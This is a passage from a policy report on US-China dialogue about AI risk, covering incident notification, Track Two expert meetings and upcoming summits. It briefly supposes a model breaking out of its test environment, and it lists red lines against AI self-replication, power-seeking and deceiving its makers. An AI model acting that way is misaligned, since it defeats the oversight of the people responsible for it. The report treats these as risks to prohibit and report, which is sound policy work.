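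*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) instead recommends keeping export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of the talks. Officials would share technical practices for dealing with cyber threats, weapons and unreliable systems, without negotiating a treaty. Such talks would be easier to start and harder to use as a bargaining chip, but they would offer China less. Events in the week of the Shenzhen summit give this approach some support. The Commerce Department released its rule on overseas data centres three days before the presidents met, and Xi still called for closer coordination on AI safety, though this did not require him to give up anything.

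Both governments also fear revealing too much. A warning that a model has broken out of its test environment reveals to the rival that the model is capable of it, and perhaps how to attack the company that built it. Disclosure could also encourage risk-taking, since in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know each other's strength often take more risks. Cold War missile notifications offer a partial answer. They gave the time and area of a test but not the missile's design. An AI alert could likewise describe the danger to the other country without explaining how the model works. Exchanging test methods is safer than exchanging test results, though a list of tests also reveals what a government worries about.

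Frequent staff changes make it harder to build on earlier meetings. Biden's team left two months after the Lima meeting, and officials who had worked on chips and tariffs took over the talks in 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander think the Geneva meeting stalled partly because of who attended, and want each government to send both senior officials and technical experts. In an Associated Press report after the September summit, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make the relationship's stability last longer. A duty office with written procedures would survive a change of minister better than an understanding between two presidents would.

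### Unofficial talks between experts

Researchers, former officials and company staff from the two countries have kept meeting even when their governments were not talking. These "Track Two" meetings are not binding, so participants can test ideas that serving officials could not raise. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua CISS have run a Track Two dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. In 2020 the leaders of the two teams, the retired American general John Allen and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, published proposals for limits on AI-enabled weapons. The two institutions have also worked on a shared glossary, because terms such as "human control" can differ in meaning between English and Chinese.

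Scientists have agreed on more than governments have. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and others proposed red lines for AI systems. They said that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own or deceive its makers about such abilities. Most of these behaviors would be good entries on a list of reportable incidents.

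AI companies have also taken part. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts twice in Geneva in 2023 to discuss safety. A broader group discussed the digital economy in October 2025, finishing on the day Trump and Xi met in Busan. In a consensus text published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025), the group agreed that AI brings risks no country can handle alone and recommended expert negotiations on tariffs, rare earths and the Entity List.

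It is difficult to show that these expert discussions changed policy. Experts had been discussing AI in nuclear command for years before the Lima statement, but the governments have not said whether those discussions influenced them. Many Chinese participants have close ties to the state, which helps ideas reach Beijing but makes it hard to tell a personal opinion from an official one. American participants can often speak freely, but those who served under Biden may have little influence on Trump.

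### From Shenzhen to Miami

It is unclear whether the official dialogue has met since September. The governments had promised another exchange by the end of November, and on November 17, two days before the presidents met, EconoTimes still described it as upcoming. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session by early December. They could argue that the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen counted, because the published texts do not say who must attend or what an exchange must cover. There is also no public sign that the incident channel is working.

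Tsinghua CISS has urged both governments to move quickly and with a clear purpose if the dialogue is to succeed. Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne's report suggests that tariff cuts and the trade truce will take up much of their time. The presidents also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the relationship, in which they could define what counts as an incident or put in writing the military promise Bessent described. Neither government has announced an AI agreement for Miami, and the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI.
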